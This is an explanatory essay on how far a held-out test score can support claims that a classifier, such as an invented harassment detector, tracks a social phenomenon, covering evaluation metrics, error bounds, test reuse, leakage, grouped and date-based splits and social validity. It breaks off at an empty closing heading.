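# What a held-out test split can and cannot show about the social validity of a machine-learning classifier

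## Two claims made from one test score

A classifier is a program that assigns each item it receives to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters do this with email, and other classifiers sort comments into harassment and everything else, or defendants into high and low risk. Developers usually don't write the sorting rule by hand. They gather examples and record a category for each one, called its label, and a training algorithm adjusts the program until its outputs fit the labels. People who assign labels are called annotators, though a model can also assign them. When several annotators judge the same item, developers often keep only the answer that most of them gave, called the majority label.

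A good fit to the training examples proves little, because a program can memorise them. Developers therefore split the dataset before training. They train the classifier on most of it and use the rest, the held-out test split, only to score the finished classifier. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the hope is that the test set will behave like a fresh sample. *Use and Misuse of Machine Learning in Anthropology* (2022) defines success in the usual way, saying that a method generalises well if its loss, a numerical penalty for wrong predictions, is about as large on the test data as on the training data. Because this definition only compares the two losses, a mediocre classifier can generalise well if its loss is similar on both sets.

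Researchers and companies often go further and claim that a classifier detects harassment, mental illness or danger. This second claim is about people rather than a dataset, and they often cite the same test score as evidence for it.

### An invented harassment classifier

Suppose a discussion site wants to find harassment among its comments. It pays one firm to label 10,000 comments. The site's engineers pick 8,000 of them at random for training and hold out the other 2,000 for testing. The firm's annotators label 600 of the test comments as harassment. The classifier finds 480 of these and misses 120. It also flags 80 comments that the annotators did not label as harassment.

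| | Labelled harassment | Labelled not harassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 480 | 80 | 560 |
| Classifier passes it | 120 | 1,320 | 1,440 |
| Total | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all classifications that match the label. Here, 480 plus 1,320 out of 2,000 match, which is 90%. That figure means little until it is compared with the score of a program that always answers "no". Such a program would be right on the 1,400 comments without the harassment label and would score 70% without finding a single case. Its score rises as the category gets rarer. Google's online course on machine learning gives the example of a category that appears 1% of the time, where such a program reaches 99% and is useless.

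Precision is the share of flagged comments that carry the harassment label, here 480 of 560, or 86%. Recall is the share of labelled harassment that the classifier flags, 480 of 600, or 80%. A site that worries most about missed abuse will care about recall, and one that worries about deleting innocent comments will look at precision, or at the false positive rate (80 of 1,400, just under 6%). The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two when they lie far apart:

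F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.83

All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most classifiers produce a continuous score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before a comment counts as harassment. A lower threshold catches more harassment but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and ROC AUC is the area under that curve. Google describes this area as the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing has 0.5. The table above records only one threshold, so its four counts are compatible with any AUC from about 0.75 to 0.99.

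These measures all compare the classifier's output with the firm's label, so they are connected to harassment only through that label.

### The two claims

The first statement that someone might make on the strength of the 90% is the generalisation claim:

> The classifier will predict labels about as well on new data drawn and labelled as the test data were.

For the invented site, this means that if the same firm labelled another batch of comments, drawn the same way and under the same rules, the classifier would match about nine labels in ten, give or take a margin that a confidence interval can express. The other statement is the claim about the phenomenon:

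> The classifier's outputs track harassment as it occurs among the people who use the site.

Even careful researchers can easily miss this difference. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) did something close to the invented example, using comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They had at least ten crowd-workers judge whether each of 115,737 comments contained "a personal attack or harassment". They split the comments at random into training, development and test sets in the ratio 3:1:1 (a development set is a second held-out portion, for choosing between versions of a model). Their best classifier reached an AUC of about 0.97 on the development set. A version of the model also predicted the verdict of ten crowd-workers better than three other crowd-workers did.

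So far this is evidence about labels, and the three researchers described the model, for their purposes, as an approximation of the crowdsourcing process. Then they ran the classifier over 63 million comments and drew conclusions about Wikipedia. One was that in 2015, moderators warned or blocked the writer within a week of an attack less than a fifth of the time. "A high proportion of attacking comments remain unmoderated," they wrote. That may be true, but the figure would be the same if moderators saw most of those comments and did not consider them attacks. A held-out score cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only agreement with the crowd-workers. Wulczyn and colleagues saw the difficulty. They closed by asking "who defines the truth for the property in question?" and acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 annotators, whose idea of a personal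 attack might differ from the Wikipedia community's.

The tool that grew out of this collaboration, Perspective API, spread the problem widely. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017 to score text for "toxicity", and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day of service. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it, 18 of which were critiques. In 83 of the remaining 223, researchers evaluated Perspective itself. In the other 140, they used it to study online discourse, to filter training text for language models, or to grade what those models wrote. Some of these researchers asked about hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models and answered with the toxicity score, without mentioning that these are different things. The score can be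 a poor measure of these other things. On tweets by members of the US Congress, a comparison that Hartmann and colleagues cite found that Perspective's scores reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human coding for incivility, whatever the threshold.

### What has to be true in between

The generalisation claim does not entail the claim about the phenomenon. The site in the example needs four further premises to infer the second claim from the first.

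1. The test comments are a sound sample of the comments that the claim covers.
2. The labels record the construct, meaning the concept they are supposed to capture (here harassment), which nobody can observe directly.
3. The labels do not all depend on one source, whose errors would then sit in the training data and the test data alike.
4. The classifier earns its score by responding to harassment, and does not reach the same score by some other route.

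If one of these is false, the claim about the phenomenon may still be true, but the test score is no longer a reason to believe it.

A classifier's test score depends on how the test comments were sampled, even when the sampling is disclosed. Only 0.9% of the comments that Wulczyn and colleagues drew at random were attacks, too few to train on comfortably, so they added comments written around the time that Wikipedia blocked a user for personal attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set, on which the classifier had an AUC of 0.97. To estimate how common attacks are, they set a threshold on the random comments. Precision and recall there were both 0.63, which means that most annotators had not called more than a third of the flagged comments attacks. Both figures are correct for what they measure, but a reader who saw only the AUC would overestimate how well the classifier works on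 an ordinary talk page. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports more generally that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, although the ranking of models often does.

A single conjunction in the annotation instructions can make labels miss the construct. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive others out of the conversation. The instructions for annotators, as Hartmann and colleagues describe them, required only one of these two conditions. The model therefore learned a wider category than the one its users read about, and matching that category would raise its score on a test split labelled under the same instructions.

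For the same reason, the argument needs a separate premise about the source of the labels. Toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the annotation scheme that produced Perspective's training data, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that agreement with such a benchmark shows that a classifier follows the scheme but does not support the construct behind it. The invented site has the same weakness to a greater degree, because one firm labelled all 10,000 comments. If the firm's rulebook omits some kind of harassment, the classifier learns to miss it too, and the test counts each miss as a correct answer.

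A classifier can also score well by treating identity words as signs of toxicity, if those words appear in the test set mostly inside insults. Jigsaw's own early tests found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely for naming an identity. Researchers who want to rule this out need what measurement theorists call discriminant validity, evidence that a measure is not really tracking something else. They seldom have it. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) examined 17 papers, published between 2020 and 2025, that measure social concepts such as bias or ideology from numerical representations of text. Eleven demonstrated discriminant validity only in part, and six not at all. The sample is small and not all the scoring functions are classifiers, but the inference from score to concept is the same.

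### Harassment as a sociotechnical phenomenon

These premises are harder to secure for harassment than for, say, pictures of handwritten digits, because harassment on a website is well described as a sociotechnical phenomenon. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) takes the term "sociotechnical systems" from science and technology studies, where it means systems with both social and technical components. By extension, a sociotechnical phenomenon arises from those components acting on each other. Harassment on a website involves a writer, a target and their history, and also the site's rules, its report button, the moderators who read the reports, and any software that decides who sees the comment.

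Most evaluation of classifiers takes place inside what Selbst and colleagues call the algorithmic frame. Once someone has chosen how to represent the data and which outcomes to use as labels, this frame covers only how well the model's outputs match those labels, including on unseen data from the same distribution. A held-out score measures the match on unseen data. A sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions around the model. Selbst and colleagues give the example of the risk assessment tool that some US courts use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing. A judge then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and may follow the tool, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some kinds of defendant than for others. A guarantee about racial disparity that holds for the tool's recommendations can therefore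 fail for the court's decisions.

Selbst and colleagues were writing about fairness, but their point also applies to detection. Wulczyn and colleagues gave their model only the text of each comment, without the author's past behaviour or the surrounding discussion. They had decent reasons for this, since anyone could test the model by typing in a sentence, and it could work outside Wikipedia. The text may well be enough to identify a crude insult, but it is plainly not enough to classify "see you at home tonight", which can be a threat if a stranger writes it and kind if a spouse does.

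### Social validity

Even an accurate detector might be one that nobody wants. Whether people want it is part of its social validity, a term from applied behaviour analysis, a field that designs and tests programmes to change behaviour, often for autistic people. The term is not standard in machine learning. Wolf (1978), in *Social validity*, proposed that the field should judge its programmes by people's opinions of them as well as by measured changes in behaviour. Taylor, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Socially Meaningful Case Conceptualization*, quote his three-part definition. The first part is the social significance of the goals, or whether they are "really what society wants". The second is the appropriateness of the procedures, and whether participants, caregivers and other consumers find them acceptable. The third is the importance of the effects, and whether consumers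 are satisfied with all the results, "including any unpredicted ones".

Wolf's successors kept his scheme but argued about whom to ask. In *Social validity as an interactive process*, Agana, Sidener and colleagues (2026) describe an influential division of these people into four groups: those who receive a service, others it strongly affects (such as parents and teachers), the immediate community, and the wider community. They also stress that opinions are meant to complement objective measures and cannot replace them.

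The idea of social validity needs some adjustment to move from therapy to software. Sickness insurance is an intermediate case, because officials assess people and decide what follows, much as a classifier's owner does. *Social validity of work ability evaluations and official decisions* applies the idea there and examines, among other things, whether clients understood the information they received about the assessment and whether they found the content suitable or offensive.

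For a classifier, social validity requires that the outputs track the phenomenon and that the people concerned find the goals, procedures and effects of using them acceptable and worthwhile. Wolf's definition covers only the second requirement. For the invented site, it is not obvious who the consumers are, since the company pays for the classifier, the moderators work with it, and the members have their comments removed. Even if all four premises held and the flags did track harassment, targets of abuse might have preferred a better way to block people, and other members might object to a program reading everything they write. Finding this out would require studies of user acceptance, because the 2,000 test comments contain no record of what anyone thought of the classifier.

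## What the held-out score establishes

A test score can support the generalisation claim almost by itself. The argument is short and mathematical. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) calls it the standard form of inference in machine learning, on which most more ambitious inferences build.

### Empirical and expected error

Let f be a finished classifier, x a comment and y the label that the annotators recorded for it. The simplest loss function ℓ gives 0 if the output f(x) matches y and 1 if it does not. The empirical error is the average penalty over the n items in the test set:

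R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

At the invented discussion site, the classifier disagreed with the label on 120 + 80 of 2,000 comments, so its empirical error is 0.10. The expected error is the average penalty over unlimited new data from the same process:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X and Y stand for a comment and its label, drawn at random from the distribution that produced the test set. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, so engineers use R̂(f) as an estimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify this:

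1. The test data are independent of the classifier. Above all, nobody trained it on them.
2. The test items are independent draws from one and the same distribution.
3. There are enough of them for the average to settle near its expected value.

These conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones will often do. A classifier may depend somewhat on the test data, for instance because its makers looked at earlier scores, but the margin of error can then become much wider. A random sample from a fixed population can replace independent draws. For data that arrive over time, a statistically stable underlying process may be enough. The number of test items needed depends on how precise an answer the user needs. Social data often violate even the weaker conditions, for instance when one person's comments appear in both the training and test sets.

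A random split makes the training and test data alike, so it cannot test what happens when they differ. MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, is an example. The textbook chapter *Datasets* recounts that in the original data from the US standards agency, Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST mixed the two sources and split them again. This was reasonable, since they wanted to compare learning methods without the added difficulty of a change in handwriting. But a score on MNIST could no longer show whether a program trained on the employees' digits could read the students'.

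### The margin around 90%

How far can the estimate be from the truth? For one classifier, chosen without looking at the test data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that holds whatever the distribution:

Pr(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To get a 95% guarantee, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 4,000) ≈ 0.030

So with 2,000 test comments the margin is about ±3.0 percentage points. This is cautious, because the inequality has to cover the worst case, a classifier that is right half the time. The usual normal approximation uses the observed error instead:

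1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000) ≈ 0.013

That gives ±1.3 points, or an accuracy between 88.7% and 91.3%. Halving either margin would take four times as many comments. Figures calculated from only part of the test set are less certain. Only 600 test comments are labeled as harassment, so by the same approximation, the 80% recall has a margin of about ±3.2 points.

Both intervals estimate how often the classifier agrees with labels made in the same way. Collecting a million more labels from the same firm would only narrow the intervals around that rate.

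### Memorising, and learning the test

A program that stored the 8,000 training comments with their labels and answered "no" to any other comment would score 100% on the training set but only about 70% on the test set. Real training algorithms can fail the same way to a lesser degree, which engineers call overfitting.

Early researchers often had so few samples that they designed and tested a classifier on the same ones. The remedy, testing on separate samples, goes back at least to Bill Highleyman, whose 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten character recognition set out many of the principles of today's shared tests. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, he also mailed his dataset to other researchers. *Datasets* quotes a 1973 textbook that calls the old mistake "testing on the training data". The textbook also describes a less obvious mistake, "training on the testing data", in which someone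 repeatedly refines a classifier in response to its scores on one test set.

One held-out split can test many classifiers with a modest loss of precision if they are all fixed beforehand. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) mentions a cartoon about jelly beans, whose point is that if you test enough colours for a link with acne, one will seem to have it. Statisticians can correct for this if they know all the tests in advance. For k classifiers fixed beforehand, the chance that any of the scores is off by more than ε is at most k times the bound for one. With 100 classifiers and 2,000 comments, the margin of error grows from 3.0 to 4.6 points.

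Engineers usually look at a score, change something and test again rather than work from a fixed list, so each new classifier depends on the test comments through the scores of earlier ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that Hoeffding's bound no longer applies in that case. According to Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, the sample an analyst needs grows with the logarithm of the number of questions if they are fixed in advance. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages over the sample, the required sample can grow in proportion to the number of questions.

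In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues use a simulation to show how misleading a reused test set can become. They generated items with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every item by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The training and test sets each held 10,000 items. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, so the usual warning sign, a gap between the two scores, was missing.

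Blum and Hardt described an attack that needs no training data. A competitor submits lists of random labels, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With k submissions and n test items, the vote's score exceeds its true accuracy by an amount that grows in proportion to √(k/n). They tried this on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The final list scored well above chance on those 4,000 but was right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

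Both groups also proposed defences. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This stops competitors from exploiting small fluctuations, and the error of the reported best score grows only with a power of the logarithm of k. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues reveals even less. If the training and test results roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they do, and otherwise gets the test result with random noise added.

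Reusing test data has done surprisingly little damage in practice. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle scores entries on one part of the test data while a competition runs and uses a second, untouched part for the final ranking, so anyone can compare the two scores. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared them for over one hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that such comparisons frequently revealed significant overfitting, but the meta-analysis deserves more weight because it is larger and more systematic. One plausible reason for the lack of overfitting is that people tend to keep or publish a model only if it clearly beats the last one, which is roughly what the Ladder enforces.

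The site's engineers need not worry if they have scored thirty versions of their classifier on the same 2,000 comments, but they should stop quoting the ±1.3-point margin. To quote it again, they need a fresh batch of comments that nobody has used to make a decision.

### Recreating ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test sets for two famous collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and tried to follow the original process. In the standard ImageNet task, a model assigns each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images in ten categories.

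For ImageNet, the researchers took new photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Like the original team, they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and they closely followed the original instructions and task format. At least ten workers judged each candidate image. The researchers removed incorrect images by hand and ended up with 10,000. They then used both the old and new sets to score models from about a decade of research.

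Every model did worse. On ImageNet the drops ranged from 11 to 14 percentage points, and on CIFAR-10 from 3 to 15. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation between old and new scores well:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. Chance was too weak to explain it, since 10,000 images leave a margin of error of at most about one point. Adaptation to the old test set, which researchers had reused for years, should have made later models lose more, because they had had more opportunity to adapt. But each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, so the better models lost slightly less. (The experiment can't exclude a kind of adaptation that lowers all models' scores by the same amount.)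 Recht and colleagues considered a difference between the two distributions the most likely cause, as the new images were slightly harder despite the researchers' care.

To see where such a difference could come from, they built three test sets from the same pool of candidate images. The sets differed only in what share of the workers had to agree that an image belonged to its category.

| How Recht and colleagues chose the images | Average share of workers who selected each image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
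|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's pattern of agreement | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers agreed | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one website, but average accuracy differs between them by about 14 points. The worker shares used to choose the images are noisy, since some rest on as few as ten workers. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) cites an argument by Engstrom and colleagues that choosing images by a threshold on such estimates is harder than it looks. This may affect how much of the original drop the harder images explain, but the comparison still shows that a small choice in data collection can change the score substantially.

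Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop in accuracy came from human annotation, where the workers, their pay and the task layout can all vary, and many categories have no exact definition. For the harassment classifier, this makes "drawn and labelled as the test data were" a hard condition to meet. The firm could repeat the job next year with new staff and a redesigned form, believe it had done the same thing, and still find that the classifier's accuracy had moved by several times the 1.3-point margin. The exact size of the drop can't be carried over from photographs to comments, but labelling could vary in a similar way because harassment is hardly easier to define than a dog breed.

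### When the order survives

Shirali and Hardt built a new version of ImageNet, called LAIONet, from LAION, a huge collection of web images with captions. They chose the images by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. Weighting each category by how common it was in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

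Their explanation fits the table above. ImageNet's workers saw each picture before accepting it, so they could favour typical views of an object, and the accepted pictures in a category came to resemble each other. A caption carries much less information about how a picture looks, so selecting by caption leaves more variety. Consistent with this, images that fewer workers had selected for the recreated ImageNet looked more like LAIONet. The drop also had little to do with pictures being unrecognisable, since CLIP, a model that matches images with text, did about equally well on the two datasets. However, CLIP may have had an advantage on LAIONet because LAION's makers had used it to filter their collection.

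In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested more severely whether the ranking of models holds across datasets. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. It has 1,000 unrelated categories, none of which appear in ImageNet, and its labels come from an automatic comparison of captions with dictionary definitions rather than from human annotators. They trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. Accuracy was far lower, at roughly 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, with similar relative improvements.

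Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every model on the new data, so their result is about model designs and does not show that a classifier trained on one dataset will work on another. By analogy, the kind of model that scored best on the discussion site's comments would be a good first choice for another site that has its own labels.

Network designs that rank well on one dataset do not always rank well on another. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen designs on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset called Insects, but they did poorly on one called Powerline. Nine well-known designs that researchers selected over many years may be easier to rank than 500 random ones.

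The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is more pessimistic about rankings of language models. Developers train these models on vast amounts of web text, and outsiders can't tell how much of it resembled the test, so a weaker model may score higher because its training data was closer to the test. Many benchmarks also combine scores from numerous tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. A site that compares commercial language models for detecting harassment should therefore trust a public ranking less than one it makes by testing the models on its own unseen comments.

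### Why the split deserves its place

The same essay calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians had advised keeping test data locked away, but researchers put it on the internet. The practice worked anyway, and some of the reasons apply as much to a small website as to a large laboratory.

A held-out test adds little expense. The invented site has already paid for its 10,000 labels, and holding out 2,000 of them only reduces the training data. The test then takes little more than a program that counts matches. Engineers can run it without a theory of how the classifier works, and they can try any training method, because one that merely memorises will usually score poorly on the held-out examples.

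The results of a shared test are also hard to dispute. In the mid-1980s, US funding agencies were wary of artificial intelligence because its researchers so often promised more than they delivered. According to *Datasets*, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, responded by paying for common speech datasets and grading projects by their scores on them. The linguist Kenneth Ward Church later described this as "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Researchers who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. Netflix ran a public contest to predict film ratings from 2006 to 2009. Matrix factorisation, a technique researchers had proposed years earlier, finally won wide recognition through the contest because everyone could see it beat the alternatives on the same hidden ratings.

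Testing two classifiers on the same comments also allows a more precise comparison than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose that the site tries a second classifier, which agrees with 88% of the labels. Although the intervals around 88% and 90% overlap, the difference may still be more than noise, because both classifiers faced the same 2,000 comments and were both right or both wrong on most of them. If only the first was right on 100 comments and only the second on 60, the difference is 2.0 points with a margin of about ±1.2. That is fairly good evidence that the first would also match more of the firm's labels on new comments. Researchers rarely make this sort of calculation, according to *Datasets*. Some published records probably beat the previous best by less than the margin of error.

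The chapter also argues that the method succeeds because the scientific questions in machine learning "are primarily about algorithms and not the populations" behind the datasets. For someone comparing two training methods, it may not matter much whose photographs or comments are in the test set, provided that the methods rank in the same order elsewhere. The site's owner can also use the split to compare classifiers, and will usually pick the better one. But a statement about how much harassment the site's members suffer is about a population, and for that the owner needs the absolute figures, which Recht and colleagues found changed easily.

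## How social data break the sampling conditions

Comments on a website are rarely the independent draws from one stable distribution that the generalisation claim requires. A few people write many of the comments, the vocabulary changes with the news, and someone has decided which comments to keep. A random split tends to hide these problems because it puts comments from the same authors and months, selected in the same way, in both the training and test sets.

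### Two people and a benchmark

In 2017 and 2018, two research groups reported F1 scores of 93% and 94% for detecting hateful tweets. In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) investigated how well the two methods would work on other tweets and found a mistake in the published code for each.

Both groups had used about 16,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy released in 2016, labelled as sexist, racist or neither. The first group, Badjatiya and colleagues, trained a neural network to turn each word into a list of numbers, using the tweets' labels as a guide, and then trained a second program to classify tweets from those numbers. They held out test tweets only when training the second program, so the network had already learned from every tweet and label in the dataset. When Arango and colleagues trained the network on the training tweets alone,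 macro F1 (the average of the categories' F1 scores) fell from 93% to 73%.

The second group, Agrawal and Awekar, wanted more hateful examples to train on, so they put three copies of each hateful tweet into the dataset. This is a normal way to handle a rare category, but they did it before the split, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test data. With 15% of the data held out, Arango and colleagues calculate a 38% chance of this for any given hateful tweet. That figure understates the leak because it is calculated over all hateful tweets, most of which have no copy in the test set. A hateful tweet in the test set has no copy in the training data only if its other two copies also fell into the test set, and the chance of that is 0.15², or about 2%.

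| Test by Arango and colleagues (macro F1) | Badjatiya and colleagues' method | Agrawal and Awekar's method |
|---|---|---|
| Original procedure | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Coding error corrected | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| Tweets from another dataset | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Same dataset, unseen authors | 43.9% | 34.9% |

(The first two rows average over three categories, the last two only over hateful and not hateful.)

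The corrected scores are still respectable, but two people wrote 65% of the hateful tweets. One wrote 44% of the sexist tweets and the other wrote 96% of the racist ones. A program that only recognised these two people and labelled everyone else's tweets harmless would score 87%. A classifier can therefore score very well on a random split by picking up the two people's favourite topics and phrases, without learning much about hate speech.

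To remove this advantage, Arango and colleagues made sure that no author appeared in both training and test data. The two methods then found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets. The test was harsh because all three versions of the split kept the dominant racist author in the training data, so the classifiers had to learn to recognize racism almost entirely from one person's tweets. The result shows that the old scores depended on familiar authors, but it is a poor guide to how well the same methods could do with tweets from many people.

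The researchers then built a better-balanced dataset by capping each author at 250 tweets per category and adding hateful tweets from another collection. On unseen authors, the methods now scored 78% and 76%. These scores may still be inflated, because about half of the hateful tweets came from a collection that supplied no harmless ones, so a classifier could raise its score by telling the two collections apart. On the separate dataset from the table's third row, F1 for the hateful category rose from about 21% to 53% and 62%. But 42% of the tweets in that dataset were hateful, so a program that flagged every tweet would have scored 59%.

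### Leakage

The two coding errors are examples of leakage, in which information unavailable in real use reaches a classifier during development and raises its test score. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 294 affected papers across 17 fields that had adopted machine learning. Their latest list, published in May 2024 on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, has 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found problems in 156 of the 171 papers it examined.

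Their definition of leakage covers any contact between training and test data, as well as the lack of a test set. It also covers features that the classifier should not have. At the invented discussion site, a field recording whether a moderator deleted the comment would predict the harassment label very well, but it would be empty when a new comment arrived. Finally, the definition covers testing on one population and making claims about another.

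The 648 papers are those that reviewers happened to check, so the number doesn't give a rate for science as a whole. A paper with leakage may still have reached a true conclusion, but sometimes the main finding disappears when the errors are corrected. Several prominent political science papers reported that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In some, the researchers had filled gaps in the data using training and test cases together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors in four such papers, the complex models no longer did substantively better in any. Readers could not have found the mistakes from the papers alone, because they were in the code and data.

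Large language models have added a kind of leakage that the person running the test may be unable to check. Developers pretrain these models on web text, so if a public test set was online at the time, a model may have been trained on the test items, and perhaps their labels too. Exposure to a comment without its label is less serious, but the comment is still no longer new to the model. If the invented site's forum is public, its comments may well be in some model's pretraining data, though the firm's labels probably aren't.

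A common check is to compare the model's scores on items from before and after its pretraining cutoff. A drop may mean that the model saw the earlier items in pretraining, but it is hard to interpret because the later items may also be about new subjects. It is safer to collect comments after the model's release, label them privately and keep them off the web.

### Splitting by author, site and date

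A random split assigns each comment separately. A grouped split keeps related comments together and puts the whole group on one side.

Splitting by author tests how well a classifier performs on comments by people who are absent from its training data. The right split depends on the claim being made. If the same regulars will write most of next year's comments, what the classifier has learned from their past comments will still help, and a random split is fair. If the owner expects many new members, or wants to sell the classifier to others, the engineers should hold out authors.

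Splitting by site tests whether a classifier has learned more than the slang, topics and rules of one community. It needs labelled comments from several sites, though holding out whole sections of one large forum could be a weaker substitute. Splitting by date means training on comments up to, say, the end of June and testing on those from July onwards. This imitates launching the classifier on July 1, so it is often the closest of the three splits to actual use.

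Grouping also affects the margin of error. Suppose that the 2,000 test comments come from 200 authors who wrote ten each. If the classifier misreads one sarcastic comment by a certain member, it will probably misread others by the same person, so ten comments from one author tell the engineers less than ten from different authors. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

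Here m is the number of comments per author and ρ is the correlation between errors on comments by the same author. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 2,000 comments carry as much information as about 714 independent ones. The margin of error around 90% grows from ±1.3 to ±2.2 percentage points.

### Hate speech over time

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), Jin, Mu and colleagues compared random and date-ordered splits on five datasets. They kept the share of abusive posts the same in both, so a change in how common abuse was could not explain the difference in scores. The table gives macro F1 for the language models they trained, RoBERTa on the English datasets and versions of the similar BERT on the others.

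| Dataset used by Jin and colleagues | Time covered | Random split | Date-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Waseem and Hovy's) | 33 months | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| Italian tweets | 26 months | 74.9% | 65.1% |
| Spanish tweets | 10 months | 73.4% | 72.7% |
| English tweets (another collection) | 10 days | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Chinese posts about gender | 8 years | 77.5% | 76.8% |

The largest drop is on the dataset with the two dominant authors. If those two were active at different times from the other authors, splitting by date also partly splits by author, and some of the 17-point drop may have little to do with changing language. Harder test tweets are unlikely to explain the drop, because a large language model that Jin and colleagues tested without training it on any of the tweets scored 7 points higher on the later test set than on the random one. The Chinese result is a reason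 not to assume that scores always fall with time. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese dataset may have aged well because it covers only sexism.

A classifier can also do worse on posts older than its training data. *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian posts from 2013 to 2022, was used to test a model trained on posts from 2020 to early 2023. The model did worse on the earlier years, while models trained on all the years were steadier. Later posts may be harder to classify than earlier ones, however. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, adapted language models to Reddit comments from single months and found that they predicted missing words better in earlier comments than in later ones. Röttger had first tried to study hate speech itself, on the social network Gab, but each month had fewer than 2,000 labelled posts, of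 which under 9% were hateful, too few for a firm result.

Newer models have the same problem, although one striking result exaggerates it. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 language models on Reddit posts year by year. The best, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. But F1 for a category falls when the category becomes rarer, even if the classifier is just as good at recognising it. Another model apparently labelled every post as harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to 29%. If GPT-4o had kept its 2017 hit and false-alarm rates, this change alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.63, which accounts for most of the drop.

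Di Bonaventura and colleagues got cleaner evidence from a second experiment, in which they replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, keeping the meaning the same. Six of the 20 models classified more than 10% of the sentences differently after the change, and GPT-4o did so for 9%. The researchers looked for signs that the sentences had been in the models' pretraining data and found none.

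### From one dataset to another

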